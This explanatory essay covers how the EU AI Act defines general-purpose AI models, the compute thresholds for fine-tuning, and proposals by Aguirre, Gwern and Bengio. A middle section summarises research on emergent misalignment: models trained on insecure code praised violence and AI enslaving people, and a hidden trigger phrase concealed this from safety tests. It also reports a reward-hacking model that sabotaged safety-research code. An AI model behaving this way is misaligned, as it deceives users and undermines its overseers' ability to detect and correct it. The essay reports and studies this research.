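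The makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most advanced models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm. Their makers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine companies that do not comply. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

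### The Commission's test

The legal definition does not specify how many tasks make a "wide range". The Commission decided that nobody could write a complete list of tasks, and on 18 July 2025 it published a simpler test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably counts as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

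- **Training.** Its developers used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic.)
- **Output.** It can generate language, as text or speech, or it can generate images or video from text.

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate amount of computing used in training:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 1.54 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is just over the limit. The Commission chose 10^23 because models with about a billion parameters typically use that much compute when trained on a large amount of data. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft guidelines set the limit at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the small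 models behind the draft figure were academic projects, unlike the commercial models it wanted to cover.

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its breadth. Among the European Commission's own examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the limit, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters is above it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developers trained it on about 11 times as much data. The Commission accepts that the measure is imperfect. It still counts a model below the limit as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well, and it excludes a model above the limit that cannot.

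The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It holds that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Images and video are usually less versatile, but a model that can draw whatever a user describes may still serve many purposes.

In effect, the output condition selects models with a large action space, and the Commission counts computer code as text. The training condition substitutes for a measure of competence, since a model might use a large action space badly.

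### Chess and transcription

The Commission applies the test to several imaginary models, each with 10^24 FLOP of training, ten times the limit:

| Model | Listed kind of output? | Result of the test | Final classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with broad training data | Yes, text | General-purpose | Probably general-purpose |
| Chess player | No | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
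| Weather model | No | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Speech transcriber | Yes, text | General-purpose | Not general-purpose if it can only transcribe |
| Music generator that sings lyrics | Yes, speech | General-purpose | Not general-purpose if it can only make music |

The chess model has more than enough training but doesn't meet the output condition, so it would be excluded even if its abilities weren't narrow. The transcriber meets both conditions and is excluded only because the Commission makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well.

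The maker of a chess model can settle the question by looking at the form of its output, but the maker of a transcriber has to judge what else the model can do. That is harder to establish, and the answer may change with the next version. If the transcriber also learned to translate, summarise and answer questions about a recording, the exception might no longer apply. Queen, the chess program that explains its moves in words, would need the same exception if its training exceeded the limit.

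The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to the definition of a general-purpose model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a legal summary from the same month, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the limit. The amendments did change who supervises some products. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the AI Office now generally has sole authority over a product built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group made both.

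### A general model adapted for one task

Most specialised products that use language models are built on an existing model. A hospital group might, for example, fine-tune (further train) a general model to write discharge letters. The product has one purpose, but the model underneath can probably still discuss law or write computer code. Under the Commission's earlier guidance on general-purpose models, a model adapted to be particularly good at one task may still qualify as general-purpose.

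If the original developer fine-tunes a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, with the same duties. Another organisation that fine-tunes it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

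If the hospital's model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the hospital group would become a provider only if it used more than 10^24 FLOP to adapt it. Few adaptations use close to that much. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and says a new provider has to document only its own changes. If the original model carries systemic risk, the duties are heavier because the adapted model is presumed to carry it too.

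If an adapter neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original developer used, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the relevant legal limit, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. For the hospital group, this would lower the threshold by a factor of 30. An original developer's secrecy can make an adapter responsible after using much less computing. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of practical cases, concludes that it remains uncertain when an adapter becomes a provider.

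Measuring an adaptation by the computing power used to make it is simple, but it works well only if small amounts of training make small changes to a model. Fine-tuning experiments have found cases where a small amount of training makes large changes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Another language model rated the answers.

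On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. These included praise for violence, dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. This is a better estimate of how often the behaviour appears, because the researchers chose the eight questions partly for their interesting answers.

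Further runs helped to identify the cause:

- **Safe code.** Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause the effect.
- **A legitimate reason.** In another run the code had the same flaws, but the user asked for them for a class on computer security. This largely prevented the effect, so the model was apparently responding to what the flaws implied about the assistant's intentions.
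- **A hidden trigger.** Some models learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. They gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when the phrase was present, so an ordinary safety test could easily miss the problem.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A later paper by Betley's group in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports rates of up to 50% for some models.

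*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, examines why the effect spreads. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to be harmful only in medicine or harmful in general. The researchers could produce the narrow version only by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced general harmfulness, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a pattern in a model's internal numerical values that resembled a toxic character and strongly affected the misaligned answers. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

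Cheating during training can have similar consequences. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that it could pass by cheating. After the model learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of tests. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways.

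These experiments are strong evidence that narrow training does not make a general model narrow. The fine-tuned models could still answer questions on any subject, and training on one task had changed those answers. Chess training could not have this effect on AlphaZero, which cannot answer questions. The experiments do not show a narrow system becoming general, because the models had already acquired their breadth from human text.

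They also reveal a weakness in the one-third criterion. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the fine-tuning would use 3 million tokens. That is about one six-millionth of the computing used to train the original model on 18 trillion tokens, so the fine-tuning would need 2 million times as much computing to meet the criterion. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still hold that such an adapter had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But an adapter who looked only at computing would have no reason to suspect a problem.

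Restricting the model's outputs therefore protects a company that wants a narrow product more than fine-tuning alone does. Waymo restricts its robotaxis' outputs to driving, and the hospital group could limit its product to filling in a fixed form and have a doctor check the result.

### Specialised systems that are dangerous

A restricted action space limits what a system can do by itself, but a person can still misuse its output. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but someone else could use the same predictions to look for poisons. Specialised models in biology raise a similar concern, since they can help a person do harm without being able to hold a conversation or make plans, and without any situational awareness.

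This is a serious objection to treating generality as the main source of danger, but a weaker argument that general and specialised models are equally dangerous. Misusing a specialised model usually requires the expertise to interpret its results, as well as materials, equipment and practical skill. A general model could help a less expert person with more of those steps. A general agent may also be able to operate a specialised program that its user does not understand.

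The EU's rules for general-purpose models would usually not apply to a specialised biology model. If it outputs only chemical structures or numbers, it fails the same condition as the chess model. It also cannot qualify as a model with systemic risk, however harmful it might be, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

Other parts of the Act apply to narrow systems because they depend on use:

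- **Banned uses.** The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, making sexual images of people without their consent. A program that did nothing except produce such images would still be illegal.
- **High-risk uses.** Stricter rules will apply from December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and from August 2028 to safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains these dates, which the 2026 amendments postponed.

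Biological research is not one of the listed high-risk areas, and the Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A biology model inside a medical device could fall under the high-risk rules, but the same model in a research laboratory probably would not. Laws against biological weapons still apply to anyone who tries to make one, but they do not require the developer to test the model before releasing it.

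Governments can write rules for specialised models without calling them general. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required American developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might do more harm at a smaller size, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

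### Aguirre's proposal

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining three properties:

- **Autonomy** is the ability to act and pursue goals with little human supervision.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks a system can do.
- **Intelligence**, as he uses the word here, is how well it does them.

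Aguirre wants governments to prevent companies from building AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, such as one that could run any large project for months without help. He would continue to allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these three properties. AlphaZero is extremely good at its task but has very little generality. A robotaxi drives well and largely by itself, but can do nothing else. A chatbot that only answers questions may be capable and general, but a person decides what to do with each answer.

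He proposes that governments track the large concentrations of computing power that advanced AI requires and cap the computing for any one system. He suggests limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Safety requirements would become stricter as a system combined more of the properties.

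Aguirre's proposal has an advantage over the EU's definition because it separates breadth from autonomy. The Commission's test is based on how much training a model has had and what it can generate, so it doesn't distinguish between a chatbot and an agent that runs commands if both use the same model, whereas Aguirre's proposal would treat them differently.

That advantage also makes the scheme hard to enforce. A language model can act as an agent once it has a harness to carry out its commands, as in Palisade Research's chess experiment, and a user can write a simple one in an afternoon. If developers may release a capable general model as a tool, users can add the autonomy themselves, and regulators would have to monitor what users build as well as what laboratories train. Aguirre's liability rules might encourage developers to make this harder, but they could not prevent it once a model's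 weights were public.

A fixed cap would also become less effective over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds a year. If that continues, a system that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^26 after two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. A cap could still slow development in the meantime, and very large training runs are much easier to detect than a change in how someone uses a model.

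### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that restrictions of this kind work against the interests of the people who use AI. He was responding to suggestions that AI could stay a tool, like a map program that proposes a route and leaves the driving to a person. Despite the title, the pressure he describes to turn tools into agents comes mainly from users and developers.

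Part of his argument is economic. A tool's advice has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. If a program takes a tenth of a second to make a decision and a person takes a minute to approve it, approval makes the process about 600 times slower. A company that removes the approval step can act faster and pay fewer staff, and its competitors will be under pressure to do the same. In some work, such as high-speed trading, a person cannot approve each decision in time.

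When Waymo's remote staff fell behind during San Francisco's power cut, for example, the company responded by starting to give its cars more information so that they could proceed with less hesitation. This was a sensible improvement that also left more of the decisions to the software.

Gwern also argues that agents are better at the tasks tools are meant to do. A system that can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem can learn more from the same resources than one that only receives the data people give it. AlphaZero's search works this way, concentrating its simulations on the most promising moves. Gwern concludes that even someone who wanted only accurate answers would have reason to prefer an agent.

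This argument is convincing about autonomy but less so about generality. AlphaZero chooses which moves to examine, but all its choices concern a chessboard. AlphaEvolve makes thousands of attempts to improve a program without access to the company's e-mail. Developers can therefore gain many of the benefits Gwern describes while keeping the action space small. This is less true of broad tasks. A system that investigates any question a user might ask will do better if it can search the web, write programs and contact people, and each addition makes it more like the systems Aguirre wants to restrict.

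Drexler's separate services offer another way to get broad results without one broad agent, but either people or a program must coordinate them. Gwern's argument about speed applies to human coordinators, and a coordinating program may become the general agent that the services were meant to make unnecessary.

Users do not always want more autonomous AI, either. Google accepted the delay of testing AlphaEvolve's circuit before building it into a chip because mistakes in hardware are expensive. When a company pays for its own errors, a slower system with human checks may be more profitable. Strict liability would extend this incentive by making companies pay for harms that currently fall on other people. Aguirre's proposal therefore tries to change companies' incentives rather than asking them to act against their own interests.

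Competition between countries is harder to deal with. If one country imposes liability and another does not, companies in the second can still offer cheaper and faster agents. Aguirre hopes that governments will agree on common limits because none of them would benefit from a system that nobody could control. This gives them a reason to cooperate only if they believe control is unlikely, since a government that expects its own developers to keep control may see a large advantage in going first.

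In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with broad abilities but no goals of its own. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities. It could also estimate the risk of harm from an agent's proposed action and block the action if the risk was too high. Such a system would not be narrow, but it would lack the autonomy that Aguirre considers essential to the danger. Its developers would still have to stop anyone from asking it which action would best achieve a goal and connecting the answer to a program that carries it out.
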